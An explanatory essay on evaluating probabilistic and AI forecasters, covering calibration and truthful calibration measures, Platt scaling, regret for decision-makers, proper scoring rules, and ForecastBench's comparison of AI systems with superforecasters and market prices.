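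In Hart's proof, forecasting is a game against a rainmaker, who decides each day whether it rains and remembers every past forecast. Suppose first that the forecaster knows the rainmaker's strategy, which may itself involve chance. Each day the forecaster forecasts the probability of rain, rounded to the nearest 10%. On days with a forecast of 70%, the true probability is then between 65% and 75%. Over enough such days, luck should move the frequency of rain by no more than another 5 points, so the forecaster can keep the calibration error to at most 0.10 against any known strategy.

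The proof uses the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928. It applies to games with finitely many moves in which the players may randomise. If a player has a good enough reply to each of the opponent's strategies, the theorem guarantees that the player also has one strategy that is good enough against all of them. The forecaster therefore doesn't need to know the rainmaker's strategy. Hart shows that N³ days are enough for an expected error of at most 1/N, which means 1,000 days for 0.10 and a million for 0.01. The proof shows only that such a strategy exists, but other researchers have since found explicit ones.

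Randomising is essential because a rainmaker who could predict each forecast could make it rain whenever the forecast was below 50% and keep the day dry otherwise, so every forecast would be wrong by at least 50 points. *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting* (2008) discusses this argument and notes that a very small amount of randomness, such as randomly rounding up or down, is enough to avoid the problem.

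A forecaster who knows nothing about the subject can guarantee low miscalibration but not discrimination. Foster and Hart conclude in *Calibeating* that anyone looking for expertise should test forecasters by their Brier scores rather than their calibration.

### When honesty looks like miscalibration

Common calibration measures can also reward forecasters for hiding what they know. Suppose the true chances in the twenty-forecast example are 20% and 80%. An honest forecaster has an expected calibration error of 0.097. One who knows the same chances but forecasts 50% every time has an expected error of 0.069, because luck matters less in one group of twenty than in two groups of ten. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) proves that, on all earlier calibration measures, replacing every forecast with the forecasts' average never increases the error, whatever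 the outcomes.

A calibration measure is truthful if a forecaster who knows the true probabilities gets the lowest expected error by reporting them. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) began the systematic study of this property and found that existing measures were far from having it. Its example uses blocks of three events: a fair coin landing heads, an event that certainly won't happen, and one that certainly will. The honest forecasts are 50%, 0% and 100%. Over 100 blocks, the coin will usually land heads slightly more or less than 50 times, which gives the honest forecasts an average calibration error of about 0.013.

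A strategic forecaster can get a calibration error of exactly 0 by deliberately giving one wrong probability in every block. It forecasts 50% for heads. If the coin lands heads, it also forecasts 50% for the impossible event, and if the coin lands tails, it forecasts 50% for the certain event. Every block then contains two forecasts of 50%, and exactly one of those events happens. This strategy doubles the forecaster's Brier score from 0.083 to 0.167.

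Proper scoring rules are truthful, but they can't serve as calibration measures. A useful calibration measure has to approach zero for accurate forecasts and stay large for inaccurate ones, and a forecaster who correctly gives every fair coin flip a 50% chance of heads still has a Brier score of 0.25. Haghtalab and colleagues come close to a measure that meets this requirement and is also truthful. They calculate a smooth calibration error on a random selection of the questions and average over all possible selections. Errors that cancel over the full set don't cancel in most selections, so a forecaster gains little by misreporting strategically. Haghtalab and colleagues prove that an honest forecaster's expected error is at most a constant multiple of the lowest any strategy could achieve.

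A calibration measure can be perfectly truthful if the forecaster has to submit every forecast before seeing any outcome. Hartline and colleagues designed a measure that splits the forecasts into those below and those above a random boundary between 0 and 1. On each side, it adds up each forecast minus its outcome and squares the total. It then adds the two squares, divides by the square of the number of forecasts, and averages the result over all boundaries.

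In the twenty-forecast example, 60% of the possible boundaries separate the two groups, giving totals of −1 and +1. Any other boundary puts all the forecasts on one side, where the total is 0. The error is therefore 0.6 × (1 + 1)/400 = 0.003. With this measure, a forecaster who knows that the chances are 20% and 80% can no longer expect to gain by saying 50% to everything. The expected error is 0.008 either way, so even a perfectly truthful calibration measure may score a forecaster no better for knowing more.

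Gokul, Hu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* that when outcomes arrive one at a time, no measure that can reliably separate calibrated forecasts from miscalibrated ones is perfectly truthful. Suppose a forecaster must predict ten fair coin flips, followed by ten events that are certain to happen. An honest forecaster gives each flip a 50% chance of heads, and if all ten land tails, it looks badly miscalibrated. If it then gave the ten certain events 50% as well, half of its twenty forecasts would come true and it would look calibrated.

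Such a run of tails has a chance of only 1 in 1,024, and longer runs are rarer still. The unavoidable reward for lying can therefore be tiny when there are many questions. Gokul and colleagues construct measures that ignore errors small enough to be luck and add a little of the Brier score, which makes honesty almost exactly the best strategy. In *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures*, Qiao and Zhao (2025) found that a measure can't be truthful in every situation if it also limits the losses of people who act on the forecasts. This conflict mostly disappears if the true probabilities contain some random variation.

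A developer who picks the version of an AI system with the lowest calibration error may therefore pick the one with the least informative forecasts. It is safer to choose by the Brier or log score and use calibration to find what needs correcting.

### Correcting an AI forecaster

The usual correction, called Platt scaling, works on the odds, which are the probability divided by one minus the probability. It changes the logarithm of the odds in a straight line:

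new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

The developer finds the values of a and b that would have given the best score on questions that have already resolved. If b is above 1, the forecasts move away from 50%, and if it is below 1, they move towards it. A negative value of a lowers every forecast. With a = 0 and b = 2, 60% becomes 69% and 90% becomes 99%. As long as b is positive, the order of the forecasts stays the same, so Platt scaling can repair calibration but can't improve how well a system ranks events by likelihood.

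Metaculus tested Platt scaling on its bots' forecasts from the first two quarters of 2025. The average Brier score improved by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions and by 0.005 on multiple-choice questions. Bridgewater's system also uses Platt scaling to move its final probability away from 50%.

Platt scaling can change which forecaster scores better. In a 2024 backtest on 177 Metaculus questions, a forecaster from the Center for AI Safety scored 0.0999 before Platt scaling and 0.0934 after it (lower is better). The human crowd scored 0.0952, so the AI beat the crowd only with the correction, and nobody had applied the same correction to the crowd's forecasts. Critics also suspected that outcomes had leaked into the news articles the system read.

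Turtel and colleagues found in 2026 that training cut their model's calibration error from 0.110 to 0.043 at best. With 965 questions in ten bins, chance alone would give even a perfectly calibrated forecaster an average error of up to about 0.03, so the best version had little measurable miscalibration left.

The untrained model's error of 0.110 also implies that shifting the forecasts in each bin by that bin's average error would have improved its Brier score by at least 0.110² = 0.012. The best training rule improved it by 0.021. This correction might therefore have achieved about half as much as training, although some of the 0.012 would come from fitting it to chance. These figures are from a backtest of one older model, so they are weak evidence about the best systems of late 2026.

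The twenty-forecast example shows the danger of fitting a correction to luck. Setting a = 0 and b = 0.61 turns 20% and 80% into 30% and 70%, and improves the score on those questions from 0.22 to 0.21. But if the true chances were 20% and 80%, the correction would worsen the expected score on the next questions from 0.16 to 0.17. Correcting in the wrong direction can do more damage. Setting b = 2, which might suit a language model whose forecasts are too close to 50%, would worsen the score on the original twenty to 0.27. The developer should fit the correction on earlier questions, freeze it before the live test begins, and check it again whenever the underlying model changes.

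Foster and Hart's method in *Calibeating* corrects forecasts without a separate fitting stage. Each time the original forecaster gives a probability, such as 20%, the method replaces it with the frequency of events on the previous occasions when the forecaster gave 20%. Over a long record, the corrected forecasts score at least as well as the originals would have without any miscalibration. This guarantee depends on the score. In *Proper Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2026) prove that forecasts which become calibrated under the Brier score also do so under every other bounded proper score, but they give an example in which corrected forecasts meet the guarantee under the Brier score and miss it under the spherical score. These results don't cover the log score, which is unbounded, so a developer who cares about the log score has to check the correction on it directly.

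A more elaborate correction can also lose information. Dimitriadis and colleagues compared the ECMWF's raw forecasts for Niamey with a statistically corrected version. The correction reduced miscalibration from 0.066 to 0.018, but it also reduced discrimination from 0.044 to 0.030. The Brier score still improved from 0.266 to 0.232. A tester who records both the raw and the corrected forecasts can check whether a correction has improved calibration at the expense of discrimination.

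## Measuring regret and the cost of acting on a forecast

Scores and calibration errors measure how good forecasts are, but someone who acts on a forecast also needs to know what its errors cost. Suppose a fruit grower can cover the trees for $25 on a night when frost is possible, and frost would do $100 of damage to uncovered trees. If the chance of frost is p, leaving the trees uncovered costs $100p on average, so covering them is cheaper whenever p is above 0.25.

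Suppose the twenty forecasts from the previous section are for frost. Frost came on three of the ten nights with a forecast of 20%, and on seven of the ten with a forecast of 80%. A grower who follows the forecasts covers the trees only on the 80% nights.

| Policy | Cost on the 20% nights | Cost on the 80% nights | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the forecasts | $300 | $250 | $550 |
| Always cover | $250 | $250 | $500 |
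| Never cover | $300 | $700 | $1,000 |
| Perfect foresight | $75 | $175 | $250 |

The forecasts had a better Brier score than the base rate, 0.22 against 0.25, but following them cost $50 more than covering the trees every night. The whole loss came from the 20% nights, because the forecast was below the grower's 25% threshold while the actual frequency, 30%, was above it. The error on the 80% nights was just as large but cost nothing, because the forecast and the actual frequency, 70%, were both above the threshold.

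If covering the trees cost $50, the threshold would be 50%. Following the forecasts would then cost $800, while always covering and never covering would each cost $1,000. The same forecasts are worth following for one grower but not for another, and neither grower can tell from the average score whether to follow them.

Twenty nights are also too few to show that the first grower should ignore this forecaster in future. If the true chances were 20% and 80%, following the forecasts would cost $450 on average, compared with $500 for always covering, so the grower would have chosen the right policy and been unlucky.

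### Two kinds of regret

Regret is the loss from what someone did minus the loss from the best of a stated set of alternatives. For external regret, each alternative is taking the same action every time. The grower's best alternative is covering the trees every time, so the external regret is $550 − $500 = $50.

Swap regret compares the cost of a person's actions with the cost under the best relabelling of those actions, meaning a rule such as "whenever you left the trees uncovered, cover them instead". That rule would have saved the grower $50. Replacing "cover" with "leave uncovered" would have added $450, so the best relabelling changes only "leave uncovered", and the swap regret is also $50.

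Swap regret can be larger than external regret but never smaller, because taking the same action every time is one of the possible relabellings. Suppose frost had come on only two of the 80% nights. Following the forecasts would still have cost $550. Always covering and never covering would each have cost $500, so the external regret would have been $50. Reversing every decision would have cost only $450, so the swap regret would have been $100.

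Anyone who acts on calibrated forecasts has no swap regret. Frost occurs on 20% of the nights with a 20% forecast, and the user has chosen the best action for that frequency. The same is true of every other forecast, so relabelling can't improve the user's choices.

If the forecasts are slightly miscalibrated, the regret is limited. An error of 5 points in a probability changes the expected loss of any action by at most 5% of the range between the best and worst results. It can therefore shift the comparison between two actions by at most 10% of that range. Averaged over all the forecasts, this means:

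swap regret per decision ≤ 2 × calibration error × range of losses

The grower's regret is limited to 2 × 0.10 × 100 = $20 per night, and the actual regret was $2.50. In *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, Hu and Wu (2024) also credit Foster and Vohra with the converse, that forecasts are perfectly calibrated if nobody who trusts them has swap regret, whatever that person's costs.

But forecasts can lead to low regret without being useful. A forecaster who said 50% every night would have been perfectly calibrated here. The grower would have covered the trees every night and had no regret, but would have paid $500 instead of the $250 needed with perfect foresight. A tester should therefore report the total cost beside the regret.

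### A score is an average over decisions

A proper score is itself a summary of such costs. The beta family of scoring rules adds up the losses of users with different thresholds, giving each threshold t a weight w(t). Schervish (1989), in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*, showed that, apart from technical exceptions, every proper score has this form:

score = ∫₀¹ w(t) × (loss at threshold t) dt

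The loss here is relative to perfect foresight, with the damage from an unprotected event set to 1. A user with threshold t therefore loses t by protecting needlessly and 1 − t by failing to protect when the event happens. Integrating this loss over all thresholds with a constant weight w(t) = 2 gives the Brier score. With w(t) = 1/(t(1 − t)), a forecast of p for an event that happens scores the integral of 1/t from p to 1, which is −ln p, the log loss.

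The forecasts' edge of 0.03 over the base rate therefore combines gains for some users with losses for others. Users with thresholds between 30% and 70% do better with the forecasts than with the base rate, which contributes 0.04. Those with thresholds from 20% to 30% or from 70% to 80%, including the grower, do worse, which subtracts 0.01. Everyone else would act the same way with either. The 0.04 and 0.01 are the discrimination and miscalibration terms of Murphy's formula, because recalibrating the forecasts to 30% and 70% would remove exactly the 0.01 loss.

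The choice of score therefore determines how much weight each decision threshold gets. A score that counted only thresholds between 20% and 30% would rank these forecasts below the base rate. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, while the log score gives those between 1% and 10% more than six times the weight of an equally wide band around 50%. The economist Reinhard Selten, whom Dimitriadis and colleagues quote, thought it unacceptable to give so much importance to small differences between small probabilities. His objection is reasonable for decisions like whether to carry an umbrella, but someone who would evacuate a town at a 1% risk needs to tell small probabilities apart.

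*A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* (Levinstein, 2017) uses Schervish's result to explain why anyone should want a proper score. A person who holds a probability often doesn't yet know which decisions will depend on it. Averaging the losses over the decisions they expect to face produces a proper score, and different expectations produce different scores. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) applies the idea to AI agents that forecast whether their own task will succeed. One of its scores, Beta(2,4), gives the most weight to a threshold of 25%. This weighting penalizes an agent that stays too confident in a failing task, since overconfidence can delay handing the task to a person.

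A tester who doesn't want to choose a threshold can plot the average loss against the threshold. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015) calls this a Murphy diagram, after similar graphs that Allan Murphy described in 1977. If one forecaster's curve is lower at every threshold, that forecaster is at least as good for every user and on every proper score. If the curves cross, the ranking depends on how much weight each threshold gets.

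Loveday, Taggart and Khanarmuei (2023), in *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts*, found such a crossing at Australia's Bureau of Meteorology, where meteorologists edit an automated system's thunderstorm probabilities before publishing them. For the tropical seas north of Australia in the summer of 2022–2023, the edited forecasts had a better Brier score than the unedited ones. The edited next-day forecasts were at least as good at most thresholds, but worse between 22% and 29%. Loveday and colleagues attribute this to a habit of capping forecasts just below 30% to match the category "thunderstorms possible" in the bureau's outlook for emergency services and similar users. A user with the grower's threshold would have done better with the unedited forecasts, despite their worse Brier score.

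Dimitriadis and colleagues found a similar disagreement in day-ahead forecasts of solar flares. A Korean agency had a better Brier score than Trinity College Dublin, 0.184 against 0.193, but an infinite log loss, because it had given zero probability to an outcome that occurred. The US agency NOAA's curve was below the Korean agency's throughout, so the choice of score didn't affect how those two ranked.

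### Forecasts for unknown users

A company that sells AI forecasts can't look up its customers' thresholds. Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023), in *U-Calibration*, proved that no single bounded proper score can protect every customer. In their example, half the events happen, and a forecaster who always says 0% or 100% is right 80% of the time. Its Brier score is 0.20, better than the 0.25 from always forecasting the base rate. For each event, a customer can bet that it will happen, which wins 0.9 or loses 0.1, or that it won't, which wins 0.1 or loses 0.9. Always betting that the event will happen earns an average of 0.40, while following the forecasts earns 0.30.

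Kleinberg and colleagues define the U-calibration error as the largest external regret that any user whose payoffs lie in a fixed range could have from trusting the forecasts. If this error is small, no such user would have done much better by acting on the base rate. They prove that this error is at most four times the calibration error when payoffs run from −1 to 1. They also give a forecasting method whose total U-calibration error grows only with the square root of the number of forecasts, whatever the outcomes.

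Forecasts can pass this test and still be badly miscalibrated. Suppose frost never comes on nights when a forecaster says 25% and always comes on nights when the forecaster says 75%. Anyone who acts on these forecasts does at least as well as they would by acting on the base rate of 50%, so the U-calibration error is zero. But a grower who could cover the trees for $20 would do so on every 25% night and waste the money.

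Hu and Wu's calibration decision loss is the most that any user, with payoffs on a scale from 0 to 1, could have gained by replacing each forecast with how often the event actually happened when that forecast was given. It is zero only if the forecasts are perfectly calibrated.

For the twenty frost forecasts, the calibration decision loss is 0.10. The worst-off user, who loses that much, can choose a bet that pays 1 if there is frost, a bet that pays 1 if there isn't, or a safe payment of just under 0.80. At forecasts of 20% and 80%, betting on the likelier outcome appears to be worth 0.80, so this user always bets. The bets win on 14 of the 20 nights and pay an average of 0.70, about 0.10 less than the safe payment. Few real users face that choice, so the measure is a poor guide to a typical user's loss.

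The ordinary calibration error can overstate even this worst case. Hu and Wu give the example of forecasts of 40% and 60% for events that happen 20% and 80% of the time, respectively. The calibration error is 0.20, but someone who takes an umbrella whenever the forecast chance of rain is above 50% loses nothing, because each forecast is on the same side of 50% as the actual frequency. They prove that the calibration decision loss is always between the square of the calibration error and twice it.

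In long records, the calibration error can be much larger than the calibration decision loss. Suppose 10,000 forecasts fall into 100 equal groups, each with an error of 10 points. The calibration error is 0.10. For a user with a threshold of 50%, only the twenty or so groups within 10 points of 50% can lead to a wrong action, so the loss is at most about 0.04. Hu and Wu use this effect to build a forecasting method whose calibration decision loss shrinks faster than any method can guarantee for the calibration error.

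### More than two outcomes

Full calibration is impractical to check when there are many possible outcomes. A forecast for seven skin conditions, with each probability rounded to the nearest 10%, can take 8,008 different values, and a tester would need enough patients with each value. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021) observes that a hospital choosing between two treatments divides those forecasts into only two groups, one for each treatment.

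They call forecasts decision calibrated for a set of users if every user in the set can correctly predict the average loss from acting on them. More exactly, for any user's losses and any decision rule that would be best for someone in the set, the average loss calculated from the forecast probabilities must equal the actual average loss. The grower's forecasts failed this test on the twenty nights, because the grower would have budgeted $450 ($200 for frost damage and $250 for covers) and paid $550.

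With decision calibration, users know in advance the average loss from their decision rule, and none of them would do better by using the rule of another user in the set. Zhao and colleagues' main theorem covers all users with at most K actions. The number of examples needed to check the forecasts, and to correct them if they fail, grows only polynomially with K and the number of outcomes, whereas for full calibration it grows exponentially with the number of outcomes. The correction barely increases squared error, if at all.

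They tested the correction on HAM10000, a collection of images of skin lesions. Before the correction, a hospital deciding whether to treat would usually have suffered much larger losses than the forecasts implied. Afterwards, the actual and forecast losses nearly matched. With 500 randomly generated sets of losses and three possible actions, the correction also reduced both the average and the largest gap between actual and forecast losses. The decisions improved only slightly, so the main benefit was an accurate estimate of the losses they would lead to.

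The theorem bounds the amount of data needed but not the computing time. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) shows that decision calibration is computationally hard even for users with two actions, and Zhao and colleagues use an approximate search in their experiments. They also warn that the guarantee concerns averages over many patients, so a hospital can't use it to promise anything to an individual patient.

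### Estimating these losses from a sample

When every forecast is different, decision-based measures have the same weakness as the calibration error. If the grower's forecasts were 20.1%, 20.2% and so on, a relabelling could assign each night the action that turned out best. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the calibration decision loss of a sample can stay above 0.11 even when the forecaster is perfectly calibrated and the sample is very large.

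In *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025) propose a measure that checks calibration over intervals of forecasts. It can be estimated from a sample, but its guarantee covers only replacing the forecasts with new values that keep them in order. In the example where frost came on only two of the 80% nights, such replacements could have saved the grower $50, while reversing the actions would have saved $100.

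Bairaktari and colleagues prefer to have users round each forecast before acting on it. Many forecasts then share the same rounded value, so the tester can estimate how often the event happens when that value is given. Finer rounding loses less information but leaves fewer forecasts in each group. With simple rounding, the best compromise for 1,000 forecasts is about ten groups, and the estimation error shrinks with the cube root of the number of forecasts. Their measure, the soft-binned calibration decision loss, has a smaller estimation error and still limits the swap regret of every user who follows the matching rounding procedure.

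### Regret against the best of several forecasters

A user may also have several forecasters and not know which to trust. Exponential weights, also called Hedge, is a safer method than relying on whichever system has the best record so far, because two systems may take turns being right, and the one in the lead may be about to fail. Every system starts with a weight of 1. After each question, the user multiplies each system's weight by e^(−η × loss), where η is a fixed learning rate. The next forecast is the weighted average of the systems' forecasts. To choose an action, the user picks a system at random in proportion to the weights and does what it recommends.

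If losses lie between 0 and 1, the expected total loss over T questions exceeds that of the best of N systems by at most:

√(T ln N / 2)

The proof follows the total weight, which starts at N. It never falls below the best system's own weight, e^(−ηL*), where L* is that system's total loss. By Hoeffding's lemma, a question with weighted average loss ℓ multiplies the total weight by at most e^(−ηℓ + η²/8). Combining these two facts gives L − L* ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8, where L is the sum of the weighted average losses. Setting η = √(8 ln N / T) minimizes the right-hand side and gives the bound.

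For eight systems, the bound is about 0.032 per forecast after 1,000 questions and 0.32 after ten. After one question it is 1.02, which is more than the largest possible loss, so the bound is uninformative. Adding systems raises the bound only slightly. With sixteen systems, it would be 0.037 after 1,000 questions.

Even 0.03 is twice the superforecasters' lead over Polymarket on the Senate races. The Brier score allows a better guarantee, because squared error favours averaging. With η = 1/2, the total regret never exceeds 2 ln N, or 4.2 for eight systems, regardless of the number of questions. That is at most 0.004 per forecast after 1,000 questions, but 0.42 after ten. Both guarantees limit only how much worse the combination does than the best system, so if all eight are poor, the combination may be poor too.

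### What the log must contain

A log of forecasts and outcomes is enough to calculate a score, or the regret of an imaginary user who always followed the forecasts. Measuring a real user's regret also requires the action they took, the alternatives they had at the time, and the loss from each option under each outcome. For a night with a 20% forecast of frost, the grower would record that the trees stayed uncovered, that covering them would have cost $25 whether or not there was frost, and that leaving them uncovered would cost $100 with frost and nothing without it. Calculating regret against the best of eight systems also requires logging all eight forecasts for every question.

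The grower can work out the loss from the other action because covering trees doesn't affect the weather. If an action changes the outcome, as a medical treatment does, it may be impossible to observe the loss from the action not taken, so the log should mark any figure for it as an estimate.

The user should record the alternatives and their losses before the outcome is known, as with the forecasts, because someone who adds options afterwards can make any decision look regrettable. Even a small change to the costs afterwards can reverse the result. If the grower decided after the twenty nights that covering the trees had cost $35, the threshold would be 35% and the grower would have taken the same actions based on the forecasts. Following them would have cost $650 and always covering $700, so a $50 loss from trusting the forecaster would have become a $50 gain.

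## Comparing an AI forecaster with markets, people and other systems

A score means little until the reader knows what a simple alternative would have scored on the same questions. Answering 50% to every question gives a Brier score of 0.25, so 0.08 is much better than that. On ForecastBench's market questions, however, 0.08 is slightly worse than copying the market price, which scored 0.077 according to Dominus (2026) in *The Copier Line*. About half of those questions had a price within five points of 0% or 100%, so they were nearly settled when the forecasts were due.

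### The edge over a baseline

The edge measures that difference:

edge = baseline's Brier score − forecaster's Brier score

Suppose 30 of 100 events happen and an AI system scores 0.11. Forecasting the base rate of 30% every time would have scored 0.21, the market price scored 0.10, and a panel of experts scored 0.09. The system's edge is 0.10 over the base rate, −0.01 over the market and −0.02 over the panel. All three figures are correct, but the company selling the system will probably advertise its edge over the base rate because that figure is the most favorable.

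An edge over the base rate shows that the system can tell more likely events from less likely ones. Its edge over the market matters to users who can already look up the market price for free, and its edge over the panel matters to users deciding whether to keep paying the experts.

The base rate should come from earlier questions, because nobody knows beforehand how often the test questions will resolve Yes. In Metaculus's spring 2026 bot tournament, 33% of the yes-or-no questions resolved Yes, compared with the site's usual figure of about 30%. Forecasting 30% every time would have scored 0.222, almost the same as the 0.221 for forecasting 33%.

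A market price is harder to beat. *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (Tabarrok, 2026) quotes a study of about a million resolved questions from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus. Events with a forecast of p% happened about p% of the time, but in some highly consequential areas the forecasts were systematically too high or too low. A forecaster with better discrimination can still beat even a perfectly calibrated price.

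Copying the price always gives an edge of exactly zero. If the price is m, the forecast is p and the outcome is o (1 or 0), the edge on one question is:

(m − o)² − (p − o)²

When p equals m, the edge is zero whatever the outcome. If the true chance is q, the expected edge is (m − q)² − (p − q)², which is positive only when the forecast is closer to the true chance than the market price is. With a price of 60% and a true chance of 70%, any forecast between 60% and 80% has a positive expected edge. A forecast of 85% has a negative expected edge, even though the true chance is above the market price, because 85% is further from 70% than 60% is.

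Subtracting the same baseline from every score doesn't change the ranking of systems that answered the same questions. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) confirmed this on 25 rounds of ForecastBench, where the ranking by edge over the market was always identical to the Brier ranking. The edge also shows whether a system did better or worse than the market, and the best system on a leaderboard can still do worse.

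### How ForecastBench calculates its scores

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, publishes a new round of 500 questions every two weeks. Half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites and half from data series, as Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger explain in *How well can large language models predict the future?* The institute runs many models itself with simple prompts, and outsiders can enter systems that use any tools, including search and multiple models. On the main leaderboard, called the tournament, forecasters see each market question with its price from about ten days before the forecasts are due.

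Systems that enter in different months answer different questions, so their raw scores depend partly on how hard those questions were. For a market question, the benchmark measures difficulty by the Brier score of the market price on the due date and subtracts it from the forecaster's Brier score. The result is the forecaster's edge over the market with the sign reversed, so a negative number means the forecaster did better than the market.

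Data-series questions have no market price, so the benchmark estimates their difficulty from the scores of everyone who answered them. It treats each score as the sum of the forecaster's skill level and the question's difficulty, and finds the values that best fit all the scores. Suppose an older model scored 0.02 worse than the superforecasters on the questions they both answered, and a newer model scored 0.03 better than the older model on a later set that both models answered. The adjustment then puts the newer model 0.01 ahead of the superforecasters, although they answered no questions in common.

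This works only if the older model was equally good on both sets. A model's knowledge goes out of date, so the benchmark stops using it to estimate difficulty more than a year after its training cutoff. Comparing the superforecasters of 2024 with a system of 2026 therefore relies on a series of models, and each step adds uncertainty.

New systems appear on the tournament leaderboard only after 50 days, because Bastani and colleagues found that rankings based on less data were unreliable. Rankings at 50 days are still imperfect. Dominus cites the institute's finding that only about 70% of the systems in the top quarter on market questions at that point stay there.

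The leaderboard converts the adjusted scores to the Brier Index, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds introduced in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*:

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100

On this index, perfect forecasts score 100 and answering 50% to every question scores 50. The index differs from the percentage of questions a forecaster got right, because someone who gave 51% to every event that happened and 49% to every event that didn't would be on the right side every time but score only 51.

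The square root also changes the apparent size of an improvement. Reducing a Brier score from 0.25 to 0.24 raises the index by 1.0 point, but reducing it from 0.05 to 0.04 raises the index by 2.4 points. When the institute switched to the index, its projected date for AI systems to match superforecasters moved from March to May 2027, although the forecasts being scored had not changed.

Kučinskas and colleagues first described the index as strictly proper, then corrected this after two readers objected. For a single question, the index is 100 minus the absolute error in percentage points, so forecasters can improve their expected score by exaggerating. ForecastBench averages the Brier scores over hundreds of questions before taking the square root. This leaves little incentive to exaggerate and ranks forecasters in the same order as the Brier score does.

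For market questions, the benchmark adds back the average difficulty of the whole pool, C, before converting. A forecaster's index is therefore:

(1 − √(C − edge)) × 100

On 11 August 2026, C was 0.0769, so an edge of zero gave an index of 72.3. The superforecasters' edge of 0.0173 gave them 75.6. The same forecasts had given them 80.3 in April, because the market questions that had resolved by then were easier on average. Indexes from different months therefore can't be compared.

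### The parity claim of July 2026

In autumn 2025, the best model on ForecastBench was GPT-4.5, with an adjusted Brier score of 0.101 against 0.081 for the superforecasters. Bastani and colleagues projected that AI would catch up around November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The top system, from Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for news, collects forecasts from several models and uses another model to set the final probability. The institute tested whether each leading system was as accurate as the superforecasters. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind.

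A p-value of 0.41 means that if Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, luck would produce a gap at least as large in the same direction 41% of the time. The result isn't evidence of a difference, but it doesn't prove equality either, because a test with too little data also tends to give high p-values. The institute called the results more consistent with parity than with AI being better. The superforecasters' median still ranked first in the announcement's table, which de Neufville (2026) reproduces in *Tetlock Among the Machines*.

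Cassi's was the first named system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions alone. The institute considers these questions the better test of human-like skill because many require judgment about new situations. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes this with two of the institute's own examples, whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. A sports database and a climate record would help a lot in answering those questions.

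Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts, also objects to how the comparison represents human forecasters. About 40 superforecasters answered the questions once, in July 2024, working mostly alone and with little updating. The company's own teams discuss questions and revise their forecasts, and it cites randomised trials in which teams beat individuals. These are good reasons not to treat the 2024 panel as the limit of human ability, though they don't show how much better a team would have done on these questions.

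The institute acknowledges that its extrapolation from 2024 becomes less reliable over time, and it announced a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026. No results had appeared by early December. In late November, after talking to people at the institute, Alexander (2026) still cited the July result in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* as evidence that AI forecasters "equal or beat" the best humans. The new round would replace the old baseline, but Good Judgment expects the new baseline to go out of date in the same way unless the superforecasters keep taking part.

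Another objection is that the comparison puts AI at a disadvantage. A reader pointed out that *How well can large language models predict the future?* compares a single model with the median forecast of a panel, which is usually more accurate than any one member's forecast. It would be fairer to compare one model with one person, or a group of models with a group of people. Cassi's system combines several models, so its result is closer to a comparison between groups.

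### Prices in the prompt

The forecasters on the tournament leaderboard could see market prices, and some models mostly repeated them. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices in its prompt. It matched the price exactly on 26 of 122 questions, and its median difference from the price was half a percentage point. Good Judgment complains that the July announcement didn't mention this problem or examine whether the new leaders were also repeating market prices.

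The superforecasters could see the market prices too, and Dominus quotes one who wrote that a price of 36% seemed about right. Access to prices therefore doesn't make the comparison between people and AI unfair, but a high score may reflect the market's accuracy more than the forecaster's skill.

ForecastBench's own models did much better when they were given the market price. The institute ran them on the same market questions with and without it. Their median index was 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, which is barely better than always answering 50%. Submitting the price itself would have scored 70.9. These models had no search or other tools, so the result doesn't show that a system like Cassi's depends on the price to the same extent.

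A system can agree with the market without copying it. In several of the leading outside entries, between 41% and 67% of forecasts were within half a point of the market price. But half of all prices were close to 0% or 100%, so competent forecasters working independently would often agree with the market too. The benchmark doesn't publish what those systems read, so an outsider can't tell how much of the agreement comes from copying.

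According to slides for ForecastBench (2025), the benchmark's earlier scoring rule compared forecasts on unresolved market questions with the crowd forecast, and used the actual outcome only once it was known. Until then, forecasters lost points for disagreeing with the crowd, even if they were right. The August reanalysis avoids this problem by using only resolved questions.

### The reanalysis against the market price

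With hundreds of entries, some will look good by luck. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a forecaster who expected that "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance." The July claim of parity is less vulnerable to this problem than a claim of victory would be, because systems from three developers came close, but first place on market questions is more vulnerable to it.

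Dominus tested all 527 entries that had at least 50 resolved market questions. For each entry, a program drew random samples from its questions 2,000 times, with repeats allowed, to estimate how much its average edge could vary by chance. Dominus used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which aims to keep false findings to at most 5% of those reported. After the correction, 442 entries were significantly worse than the market price and none was significantly better.

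Two entries came close. Cassi's system had an edge of 0.0220 (95% interval 0.0055 to 0.0403, p = 0.004), and the superforecasters' median had an edge of 0.0173 (95% interval 0.0016 to 0.0354, p = 0.017). Either result would be significant if only one forecaster had been tested, but an entry singled out from 527 needs a p-value below about 0.0001.

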